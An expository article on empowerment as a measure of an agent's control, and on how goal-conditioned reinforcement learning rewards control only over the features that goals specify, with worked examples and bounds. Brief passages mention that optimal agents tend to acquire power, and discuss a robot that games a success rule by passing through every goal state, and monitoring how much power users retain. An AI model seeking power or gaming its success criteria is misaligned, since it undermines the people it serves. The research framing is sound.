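# Empowerment over the goal space: what kind of control multi-goal training rewards

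## Empowerment, goal-conditioned training and the goal space

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much control an agent has over its own future. An agent whose choices make no difference to what happens next has zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinct outcomes has three bits, because 2³ = 8. Engineers usually write a new utility function for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one that would suit any body in any environment, so they proposed this measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They summarized it informally as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

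Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many goals. The agent receives a goal at the start of each attempt and earns reward for achieving it. The designers of the training decide what a goal can specify. A robot arm's goals might be positions for a block, photographs of a table, or sentences.

Research on empowerment and research on goal-conditioned training developed separately, but *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) showed that the standard goal-reaching objective is a special case of an objective from the empowerment literature. Training on many goals therefore rewards a form of control, though only over outcomes that the goals distinguish. Part of the interest in this comes from AI safety. Optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, and *Goal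 Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) argues that recognising such an agent requires a way to measure power.

### States, actions and policies

Empowerment and goal-conditioned training describe an agent in the same way. At each moment the environment is in a state s, which fully describes it, including where the objects are, how fast they are moving and which switches are on. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

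Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that the agent receives after every step. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Calculating empowerment requires only the states, actions and transition probabilities, not a reward.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

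The calculation starts from mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Take a robot that presses a switch half the time, at random. Let X be whether it presses, and Y whether a lamp is then lit.

- If the lamp lights exactly when the robot presses, one look at the lamp reveals the choice, and I(X;Y) = 1 bit.
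- If someone has cut the wire, the lamp reveals nothing about the choice, and I(X;Y) = 0 bits.

Mutual information depends on how often the robot chooses each action as well as on the wiring. If the robot presses nine times in ten, the mutual information is only about 0.47 bits even with an intact wire, because an observer could have guessed most of its choices in advance. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over X could produce, C = max I(X;Y) over all p(x), so it depends only on the wiring. It is 1 bit for the intact wire and about 0.53 bits for a faulty switch that leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten.

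Klyubin and colleagues point to a second difference between mutual information and capacity. Mutual information is symmetric. The lamp and the press give equal information about each other, so a high value does not show which causes the other. Capacity, however, presupposes that someone can set X at will, which is why it can serve as a measure of influence.

### The 2005 definition and its outcome variable

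Empowerment is channel capacity with an agent at the sending end. Klyubin and colleagues took the transmitted signal to be a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the received signal to be the reading of the agent's own sensor n steps later. With O for that reading,

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; O) over all p(aⁿ).

Empowerment is a maximum over all probability distributions over action sequences, so it depends on the agent's situation and not on how the agent actually behaves. When actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

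Whether two actions have different outcomes depends on how we choose to define an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this in 2005 with a reader who can turn a page with either hand. If the outcome is the page now visible, both actions have the same result. If it includes what the reader feels and sees during the turn, the results differ. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient will never know of this ability without perceiving some consequence of it. Klyubin and colleagues defined what an agent does "solely in terms of what it perceives," so empowerment depended from the start on what the agent observes.

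Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured this dependence in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). An agent on an endless grid can step to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. It can reach 61 cells within five steps, so if its sensor reports only its own position, its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. With the position sensor unchanged, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box never blocks the agent and the sensor does not detect it. When they added the box's position to the sensor reading, without changing the agent's actions or the world, empowerment close to the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because finishing in the same cell with the box in different places now counted as different outcomes.

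They also tried a box that the agent could not move. Such a box lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at the worst spots, because it blocks some paths. Including this box's position in the sensor reading did not change empowerment, because a feature adds to empowerment only if the agent can affect it.

Klyubin and colleagues' original definition of empowerment allows us to replace the sensor reading with any function of what happens after the actions, such as the whole series of later readings or the contents of the agent's memory. Measuring empowerment over only the position of a block therefore fits the original definition.

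The 2005 agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions (open-loop control). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later let the agent react to what it observes along the way (closed-loop control) and defined the outcome as the entire sequence of states over T steps. In their version, empowerment cannot exceed T log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of available actions. An agent reaches that limit only if every action can be identified from the sequence of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that the measure does not involve goals.

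Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that an agent trained to seek empowerment may score well by disturbing variables that it can control but that have no meaning. They therefore narrowed the outcome variable by hand. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the outcome was the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over health would include the skill of lowering it. In a task with a simulated ant that can kick a ball, one version used all 42 degrees of freedom as the outcome and another used only the ball's position. In a building task, the outcome was the nine coordinates of three cubes. The policy still received the full observation.

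### Being in control and exerting control

Capacity describes what an agent could do, whereas a trained policy does something in particular. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there is in control, since every trail is still open, while one who chooses a trail and walks down it is exerting control.

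Their formal versions use the idea of a skill. A skill is one behaviour from a learned set, and a code z, which the policy takes as an extra input, selects it: π(a|s,z). Each way down the mountain is a skill. Let Z be a code drawn at random, with every code equally likely, and let S₊ be the state at some random later moment. The effective empowerment of a set of skills, from a starting state s₀, is the information that the code carries about that later state:

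effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀).

Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills could achieve from s₀. It describes a state, while effective empowerment describes a particular set of skills started from that state. "Empowerment" alone usually means potential empowerment.

Suppose eight trails lead from the peak to eight different valleys, and the outcome is the valley where the hiker ends up. Potential empowerment at the peak is 3 bits. A hiker who takes each trail equally often also has 3 bits of effective empowerment, one who picks between two trails with equal probability has 1 bit, and one who always takes the same trail has none. A hiker who climbs to the peak and sits there also has zero effective empowerment, even though potential empowerment is greatest there.

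The time at which S₊ is sampled determines the measure's horizon. In this formulation, sampling stops the process at each step with probability 1 − γ, so a γ close to 1 means a long horizon. Ji and colleagues computed potential empowerment on a grid of two rooms joined by a door. With γ = 0.5, the high values were at the door and in the middle of each room. With γ = 0.95, they were concentrated around the door, where going left or right quickly leads to quite different places.

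Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which called the effective kind "actualized", and they complain that later work has sometimes confused the two. The confusion matters in training because methods that learn skills from a fixed starting state raise effective empowerment from that state but do not teach the agent to look for a better one.

### Training on many goals

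A goal-conditioned policy has the same form as a policy with skills, but with a goal g in place of the code z. Given the state s and the goal g, the agent chooses its action a according to π(a|s,g). The goal space G is the set of goals that the agent can receive.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats each goal as a test that a state either passes or fails, a formulation still in use. A goal can specify the whole state, so that exactly one state passes, or only some of its properties. If the states are points (x, y) on a plane and a goal is a value of x, every point on the vertical line at that value passes.

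Their method also needs a goal map, now usually written φ, which takes any state and returns a goal that the state achieves. In the example of the plane, φ(x, y) = x. Two states with the same φ(s) count as the same outcome, however much they differ in other ways. The features that φ keeps are the goal features. Often φ only deletes entries from the state vector. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot with coordinates x, y and z whose goals concern only x and z, so φ is a small matrix that drops y.

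Hindsight experience replay uses the goal map φ to learn from failed attempts. If an agent is meant to bring a block to one spot but leaves it at another, it earns no reward, but the attempt is still a good demonstration of how to bring the block to the second spot. The algorithm therefore stores the episode again with φ of the final state in place of the original goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced the technique, tested it on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a string of n bits matches a target. A standard deep learning agent solved the puzzle only up to n = 13 without this relabelling, but up to n = 50 with it.

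An exact match almost never occurs on a continuous scale, so most systems count g as reached if the distance between φ(s) and g is at most a tolerance ε. *ACDC* (2026), a training method for robotic manipulation, gives a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, while Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 for every step the agent spends at the goal. A designer can instead use the negative distance as a graded reward. The Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* page documents a widely available simulated robot task that offers both kinds of reward. Choi and colleagues observe that choosing the goal space and distance often requires knowledge of the task.

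That robot task is one of a set that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released for general use in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. It shows how much φ can leave out. A simulated arm has to grasp a box and carry it to a target on the table or in the air. The goal is the box's desired position, given as three numbers, with a tolerance of 5 cm. The agent also observes the gripper's position and velocity, and the box's rotation, speed and spin. None of these affects whether the goal is met, so a box that arrives upside down counts as a success. In a companion task with a robotic hand, the goal is instead a rotation of a block about one axis, and the block's position does not matter.

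Pfammatter and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to climb onto a box, using a narrow φ that keeps only the position of the robot's body. They chose this φ because positions are easy to specify as goals and straight-line distance between them makes sense. The robot is rewarded for being on top of the box, whatever its route or posture.

In all these systems, the policy takes both the state and the goal as input. When a designer drops a feature from φ, the agent can still observe that feature and act on it, but the reward no longer depends on it directly.

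The last ingredient is the goal prior p(g), the probability distribution from which training draws its goals. The choice of prior can determine whether training works at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues could at first train an arm to pick up a box and hold it in the air only if half of the episodes began with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table. Pfammatter and colleagues change the distribution during training so that the agent mostly practises tasks of moderate difficulty. Theoretical work usually assumes a uniform prior, which gives each of N goals the probability 1/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use a uniform prior, and note that how much information a goal carries depends on the prior.

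### A robot with a block, a lamp and a coin

A small invented example illustrates these definitions together. A robot works at a table with a block that can be in 4 places and a lamp that can be on or off. Its gripper can be in 8 positions. A coin on the table shows heads or tails, and someone else flips it independently of what the robot does. A state is s = (block, lamp, gripper, coin), so there are 4 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 128 states.

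Assume the robot has time in each episode to put the block in any place, set the lamp either way and finish with the gripper in any position, in every combination. It cannot touch the coin. The values are discrete, so the goal test needs no tolerance, and the robot achieves g when φ(s) = g at the end of the episode. The goal prior is uniform. Three designers might choose three different goal maps.

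| What the goals name | What φ keeps | Number of goals | States that achieve each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block | The block's place | 4 | 32 |
| The block and the lamp | The block's place and the lamp's setting | 8 | 16 |
| Everything | The full state s | 128 | 1 |

Under the first map, a table with the lamp on and the coin showing heads is the same outcome as one with the lamp off and the coin showing tails, if the block is in the same place. Under the second map, these outcomes are different because the lamp's setting differs. Under the third, any difference makes two outcomes distinct, including a difference in the coin.

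The robot, the table and the observations are the same in all three cases. When goals specify only the block, φ drops both the lamp and the gripper. The robot does not need the lamp to reach any of these goals, but it cannot move the block without the gripper. It cannot control the coin, whichever features φ keeps. Does each goal map reward control over only the features that the goals specify, over the means of changing them as well, or over everything on the table that the robot can change?

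## How goal-reaching rewards control over the goal features

Goal-reaching training directly rewards control only over the features that φ keeps. The argument treats the goal as a message. Training draws a goal G from the prior p(g) and passes it to the policy, the robot acts, and the episode ends in a state S. An observer who knows the policy but not the goal then tries to infer G from S. The easier this is, the more the goal has affected the world. The mutual information I(G;S) measures that effect, and it is the effective empowerment of the goal-conditioned policy, with goals in place of skill codes.

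### From mutual information to distance

The entropy of the goals, H(G) = −Σ p(g) log p(g), is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the final state. For four equally likely goals it is 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(G|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S) = E[log p(g|s) − log p(g)],

where E is the average over goals and the final states they lead to.

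The difficult term is p(g|s), the probability of each goal given the final state. Computing it exactly means summing over every path by which each goal could have led to s. Barber and Agakov showed in 2003 that one can substitute any other distribution q(g|s), and the result will never be too high:

I(G;S) ≥ E[log q(g|s) − log p(g)].

The substitute q is the decoder, a model that assigns probabilities to goals given the final state. Subtracting the right side of the inequality from the left cancels the log p(g) terms and leaves E[log p(g|s) − log q(g|s)]. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the decoder's. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, which proves the inequality, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*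 (2023) points out that evaluating this lower bound does not require a formula for the probability of each outcome given the message. For a robot, samples of goals and final states are enough. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the bound to empowerment, with a decoder that inferred the agent's action sequence from its result.

Choi and colleagues inserted a particularly simple decoder. They took the goal space to be the same as the observation space, so that a goal is a complete vector s of d numbers, and let q(g|s) be a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on s with a fixed width σ. With natural logarithms,

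log q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²).

The bound then becomes

E[log q(g|s) − log p(g)] = −E‖g − s‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

where the constant is H(G) − (d/2) log(2πσ²). The policy affects neither part of the constant. Raising the bound therefore means reducing the squared distance between the state and the goal, which is exactly what a standard goal-reaching reward asks for. (The main text of the paper prints the factor as 1/σ² and its appendix as 1/(2σ²). The appendix is right, but the best policy is the same either way.)

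Many systems use a reward that depends only on whether the agent succeeds, and a similar decoder works for them. With N goals, the decoder gives probability x, greater than 1/N, to the goal that the final state achieves and divides the remaining 1 − x equally among the others. Then log q has one value for success and a lower one for failure, so the bound increases linearly with the success rate.

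### One objective, many methods

The same bound covers methods that learn skills without goals from a designer. The table below gives the main entries from Choi and colleagues' table of these methods. The methods differ in the form of the goal or code, in the decoder, and in how much of the decoder can change during training.

| Method | Goal or code | Decoder | Part that training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
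| Standard goal-conditioned training | Vector of numbers | Gaussian centred on s | None |
| Adaptive-variance variant | Vector of numbers | Gaussian centred on s | The widths |
| Linear variant | Vector of numbers | Gaussian centred on As | The matrix A |
| DIAYN | One of a finite list | Classifier | The whole classifier |
| DISCERN | A state, such as an image | Comparison of embeddings | The embedding |
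| VISR | Vector of numbers | Bell-shaped distribution over directions | The function that gives its centre |

Choi and colleagues introduced the methods in the second and third rows. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") trains a set of skills that a classifier can tell apart. In the DISCERN row, an embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image.

*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), which introduced DISCERN, observes that a method that trains its decoder is also learning a reward function, because the decoder supplies the reward. A learned decoder can move closer to the true probabilities and tighten the bound, but the reward then changes throughout training. Choi and colleagues found that a flexible decoder could overfit to the nearly random behaviour of an untrained policy. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes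 a related problem. Early in training, all skills tend to end near the starting state, so a learned decoder cannot distinguish them. Every skill then earns about the same small reward, which does not encourage them to diverge. The fixed Gaussian decoder avoids this because it always rewards moving towards the specified goal.

### Replacing the state with the goal features

Choi and colleagues' main derivation requires goals that specify everything the agent observes. We can remove that requirement by centring the Gaussian on φ(s) in place of s. The same algebra then gives the reward

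−‖g − φ(s)‖² / (2σ²),

which is the graded reward in tasks where φ keeps only, say, a block's position. The step is small, and the appendix to their paper already allows the centre to be a general function of the state.

The substitution changes which mutual information the reward bounds. A decoder that receives only φ(s) cannot use anything else about the final state, so

I(G;φ(S)) ≥ E[log q(g|φ(s)) − log p(g)].

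*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that goals are full states. It reaches the same conclusion about how to relax this assumption: a general goal map would require measuring the diversity of skills over the goal-relevant variables, for example through I(Z;φ(S′)), where S′ is the later state.

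### Ceilings on the rewarded information

Three inequalities limit how much information goal-reaching can reward:

I(G;φ(S)) ≤ I(G;S) ≤ H(G) ≤ log₂ N,

where N is the number of goal values that φ can tell apart.

The first follows from the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us count the information in S in two instalments. Knowing S includes knowing φ(S), so

I(G;S) = I(G;φ(S)) + I(G;S|φ(S)).

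The last term is the information about the goal that the dropped features add once φ(S) is known. It cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It is also the part of I(G;S) that is not rewarded, because any two states with the same φ(s) get the same reward.

The second inequality holds because I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S), and the remaining uncertainty H(G|S) is nonnegative. The third holds because log₂ N − H(G) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the goal prior to a uniform distribution over N goals, which is also nonnegative.

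These ceilings apply to a policy trained on one set of goals. Goal-space empowerment is the largest I(Z;φ(S)) that any set of behaviours could achieve from a given state. Goals are one possible choice of the code Z, so I(G;φ(S)) can never exceed this maximum.

A finer goal map can never lower goal-space empowerment. If φ₂ keeps at least the information in φ₁, then φ₁(s) can be worked out from φ₂(s), and the chain rule gives I(Z;φ₁(S)) ≤ I(Z;φ₂(S)) for every set of behaviours. The best set under φ₁ therefore does at least as well under φ₂. This result is about what the robot could do with the same actions and time limit. A trained robot may still do worse with more goals, for instance because it practises each one less often.

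### Counting bits on the robot's table

The robot from the earlier example can bring about 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 combinations of block, lamp and gripper states, or 6 bits. The counts below assume a uniform goal prior.

| What φ keeps | Number of goals | Entropy of the goals | Goal-space empowerment | Control outside φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Block and lamp | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
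| Block, lamp and gripper | 64 | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Everything, including the coin | 128 | 7 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |

The last column applies the chain rule to a robot whose code Z selects one of the 64 combinations, so I(Z;S) is 6 bits. When φ keeps only the block, φ(S) contains 2 of these bits. The reward does not depend on the other 4, of which 1 concerns the lamp and 3 the gripper's final position.

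The coin adds nothing to the information Z carries about the final state, even if the robot can see the coin and react to it. By the chain rule, that information equals Z's information about the coin plus its information about everything else once the coin is known. The first term is zero because the coin does not depend on the robot's choices. The second is at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits.

Including the coin in the goals can still disturb training. With a success-or-failure reward, a fair coin whose last flip comes at the very end halves every policy's success rate but leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the robot can see beforehand that the coin has landed the wrong way, the attempt has already failed, and the robot has no reason to place the block correctly. A squared-distance reward avoids this problem because the coin's error is a separate term that the robot cannot change.

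### From success rates to bits

A robot that always puts the block where its goal specifies has 2 bits of control over it. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three places. Then

I(G;φ(S)) = log₂ 4 − h(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits,

where h(0.9) is the entropy of an event with a 90% chance. The second term is the observer's uncertainty about whether the robot succeeded, and the third is the uncertainty about which goal it had if it failed. At 50% success the figure falls to 0.21 bits, and at 25%, which is pure chance, to zero.

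Modirshanechi and colleagues show that evenly spread errors give the least information for a given average success rate, so this formula is a lower bound for any pattern of errors. If the robot's mistakes always put the block one place too far to the right (with the last place wrapping round to the first), a 90% success rate carries 1.53 bits, because each wrong placement could have come from only one goal. They also derive an upper bound, here 1.8 bits, for consistent policies, which are at least as likely to reach a goal when pursuing it as when pursuing a different one.

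The dropped features can contain the missing information. Suppose the robot still misplaces the block 10% of the time, with evenly spread errors, but its gripper always ends up beside the correct place. The full state then reveals the goal, so I(G;S) is 2 bits. The block's position provides 1.37 bits, and the remaining 0.63 bits are I(G;S|φ(S)), the unrewarded part. A decoder trained from experience on the full state could infer the goal from the gripper's position and give full reward even when the block is misplaced.

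Modirshanechi and colleagues also connect success to control without going through a loose bound. They define goal sensitivity as the average improvement from giving the policy the right goal instead of a randomly chosen one. If the goal has to hold at one fixed time and the N goals are equally likely, they prove that

success rate = goal sensitivity + 1/N.

The proof is for goals that are full states, but it also holds for any φ with finitely many values, since each final state still achieves exactly one goal. The robot with 90% success on block goals has a goal sensitivity of 0.65. Any change to the policy that raises its success rate raises its goal sensitivity by the same amount. In a deterministic world, the link to empowerment is also exact, because N times the best possible success rate is the number of reachable outcomes, and the logarithm of that number is the 2005 measure of empowerment.

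### Tolerance, scaling and the goal prior

For continuous features, the number of distinguishable outcomes depends on how precise the goal test is. Suppose each goal specifies a position on a table 1 m square. If the designer divides the table into 5 cm cells, there are 400 cells and the ceiling is 8.6 bits. With 1 cm cells, there are 10,000 and the ceiling is 13.3 bits. Halving the cell width adds 2 bits, one for each dimension of the table.

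Square cells simplify the usual distance test. Plappert and colleagues' box task uses a tolerance of 5 cm, which accepts any position within a disc 10 cm across. A robot that always meets this test on the table therefore has at least about 7 bits of control over position. A success-or-failure reward gives it no incentive to be more precise, because a block 4 cm from its target gets the same reward as one exactly on it. A graded distance reward does favour further precision, limited in practice by the accuracy of the robot's movements.

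The scale of each feature determines how much an error in it reduces the reward. Suppose φ records the block's position in metres and the lamp's setting as 0 or 1, and the reward is the negative squared distance. The penalty is 1 for leaving the lamp in the wrong setting and 0.01 for leaving the block 10 cm out of place, so a robot with time to correct only one error will set the lamp. If the designer records the position in centimetres instead, the table is the same and φ distinguishes the same outcomes, but the penalty for the block rises to 100 and the robot will move the block.

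In the decoder, this weighting corresponds to the width of the Gaussian. If each feature has its own width σᵢ, its squared error gets a weight of 1/(2σᵢ²), so a narrower width makes the feature more important. Scaling all the widths by the same factor only multiplies the reward by a constant. Unequal weights affect the best policy only when the robot can't get every feature right at once. Choi and colleagues' adaptive-variance variant learns the widths, and in a test with simulated wind it gave less weight to a coordinate that random forces made hard to control.

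The goal prior affects both the ceiling and the incentive to use the goal. Suppose 97% of the robot's goals name the same place for the block, and the other three places are named in 1% each. The entropy of the goals is then only 0.24 bits, although goal-space empowerment is still 2 bits. A robot that ignores its instructions and always puts the block in the most common place succeeds 97% of the time with zero goal sensitivity. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, when the goal has to hold at one fixed time, the success rate of the most goal-sensitive policy is below the best possible rate by at most the difference between the largest and smallest goal probabilities. That difference is zero for a uniform prior and 0.96 here.

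A uniform prior over goals can understate empowerment when some goals are out of reach. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must move to one of two new states and cannot stay where it is. Its empowerment is 1 bit. If training draws goals uniformly from all three states, including the current one, the goal can carry at most 0.92 bits of information about the outcome. *Hierarchical Empowerment* makes a similar point about hand-chosen goal regions. If the region is too small, the agent learns fewer skills than it could, and if it is too large, many of the agent's skills are redundant. The paper's method therefore learns the region along with the policy.

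### The limits of the link

The fixed Gaussian generally provides what Choi and colleagues call "a very loose bound" on mutual information. For example, suppose a robot's goals are spread uniformly over the 1 m table and its placements miss by random Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction. Ignoring the table's edges, its behaviour carries about 9.2 bits of information about the goal. A decoder with a width of 1 cm gives exactly that figure. One with a width of 10 cm gives 4.0 bits, and one with a width of 1 mm gives −127 bits, because it assigns almost no probability to an ordinary miss. Learned decoders can also give loose bounds. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with a simulated ant and 1,000 DIAYN skills, the estimate was −16.8, although mutual information is never negative.

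Because the bound is loose, the reward and the mutual information can also move in opposite directions. A robot that always puts the block one place to the right of its goal position has a success rate of zero, yet its behaviour carries the full 2 bits, because an observer who knows this habit can infer every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that any such relabelling leaves the mutual information unchanged and removes the lower bound that success would provide. If further training brings the robot to 50% success with evenly spread errors, its reward rises while the information falls from 2 bits to 0.21. Goal-reaching therefore rewards a narrower kind of control than mutual information measures, since each goal has to produce its own designated outcome.

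The link also depends on when the goal has to hold. Some training schemes count an attempt as successful if the agent reaches the goal at any moment within a time limit. With no bonus for speed, a robot could drag the block through all four places on every attempt and achieve every goal without using its instructions. Its success rate would be 100%, but its goal sensitivity would be zero. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, under this kind of rule, the policy with the most control, as they define it, does not always earn the highest reward.

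The objective concerns effective empowerment, so it does not by itself send the robot to states with more options. To make agents seek out such states, Ji and colleagues added a second policy in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. The first policy learns skills, and a decoder tries to identify each skill from its result. The decoder's success at this gives an estimate of the potential empowerment of the state where the skills began. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to move the agent to states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, the second policy acts first, and then the agent carries out a randomly chosen skill from the state it has reached. Ordinary goal-conditioned training has no such second policy. The robot receives its full reward even if an episode ends with the block in the right place but the arm jammed behind it.

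## Why control over all states differs from reaching goals

An agent can have a great deal of control over the full state and still be unable to reach any goal it might have. However, an agent that reliably reaches many different goals must have a certain minimum of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved both results in November 2026. They studied a human with a robot assistant. The human has one of N possible goals, the robot does not know which, and the robot's behaviour affects how much power the human has. The mathematics applies to any agent with goals, including a robot trained on many of them, because the assistant's policy becomes part of that agent's environment.

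### Measuring power by the goals an agent can reach

The proof connects empowerment to a measure of power based on goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed this measure as something an AI system could increase on people's behalf. They objected that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. In their framework, a goal is the set of states in which it counts as achieved. Each value g of a goal map φ defines such a goal, the set of states with φ(s) = g.

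For each goal in a chosen family, the measure estimates the capability C(s,g), which is how likely the person would be to reach the goal if they were pursuing it, discounted by how long it would take. Capability is 1 if the current state already achieves the goal and 0 if the process has ended without achieving it. Otherwise, it is γ times the expected capability at the next state. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person would certainly reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73. The calculation uses a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes.

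Individual power combines the capabilities:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal in the family. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits, just as with empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from axioms. Adding an unreachable goal to the family must not change a person's power, and power over two unrelated situations must add up. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, a 50% chance at each of two goals contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum, half as much as one goal the person is certain to reach.

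Because individual power favors reliability and allows for mistakes, it can be lower with many options than with few. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing from a menu of k options, who picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how careful they are. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power is highest at about 19 options, where it is 2.4 bits and the person gets what they want 53% of the time. With 100 options, the success rate falls to 17% and individual power to 1.5 bits, but empowerment rises to log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because it is calculated as if the person could use every option without error.

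### From reaching goals to empowerment

Between these two measures lies what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. This is the I(G;S) of goal-conditioned training, with the trajectory (the whole sequence of states over T steps) in place of the final state. They prove that

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the actions taken ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from an observer who guesses the goal by checking which one the trajectory achieved. Assume that no trajectory can achieve two goals. The guess is then right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of a guess into the greatest uncertainty that could remain. If p is the success rate, averaged over N equally likely goals, and is at least 1/N, the trajectory must reveal at least

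log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

bits about the goal. This is the earlier formula for evenly spread errors, so it again gives 1.37 bits for the robot with four places for its block and 90% success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate p from individual power, as 2 to that power divided by N. Discounting and a large ζ can only make this figure lower than the true success rate, so the floor remains valid but becomes more cautious. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, it falls to 1.0 bit for the same robot. More individual power always means a higher floor, up to log₂ N when every goal is certain.

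The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions contribute to the trajectory. Ordinary mutual information can overstate that contribution when people react to what they see. If lamps light up at random and someone always points at the one that has just lit up, their actions do not affect the lamps, yet mutual information would count the perfect match between them as control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, it counts only how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, given the states already observed, so the person pointing at lamps scores zero.

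Empowerment comes last because it is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, including the person's real behaviour.

Part of the gap between empowerment and goal revelation comes from behaviour the goal does not explain, such as random fidgeting along the way. This part is zero when each goal leads to a fixed, deterministic policy. The rest is control the person could exercise but does not. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits of control to pursue them, however much the environment allows.

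The floor on individual power cannot exceed empowerment, but individual power itself can, as Heitzig and Potham proved for one-step choices by a perfectly rational person. Suppose a person has two goals and two actions, and each action achieves its own goal 90% of the time and the other goal 10% of the time. Empowerment and the floor are then both 0.53 bits, while individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits.

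Real goals often overlap, so that one trajectory achieves several. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide another floor for this case. Let P be the rate at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and let K be the average number of goals that a trajectory achieves, intended or not. A randomly chosen goal then succeeds with probability Q = K/N, and

goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

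With four goals, 90% success and one goal achieved per attempt, the floor is again 1.37 bits. If each attempt achieves two of the four goals on average, the floor drops to 0.53 bits. It drops to zero for the robot that drags its block through all four places on every attempt, because its perfect success rate is no better than chance. Both P and K can be estimated from records of a system in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this floor to monitor how much power users retain, but not as a reward, because a measurement becomes unreliable when a system is trained on it.

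### Nine bits of empowerment and no attainable goal

The chain does not hold in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who starts in a central hub surrounded by four rooms, each a possible goal. The hub also has a board of 7 toggle switches, which matter to none of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. The robot decides whether the toggles work or the doors do.

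If only the toggles work, the person can make one of 7 flips or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 distinguishable choices. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But a person trying to enter a room stays in the hub whichever room they want, so the trajectory carries no information about the goal and the success rate is zero.

If only the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The person can reach any of the four goals with certainty, and the trajectory contains the full 2 bits of information about which goal they had.

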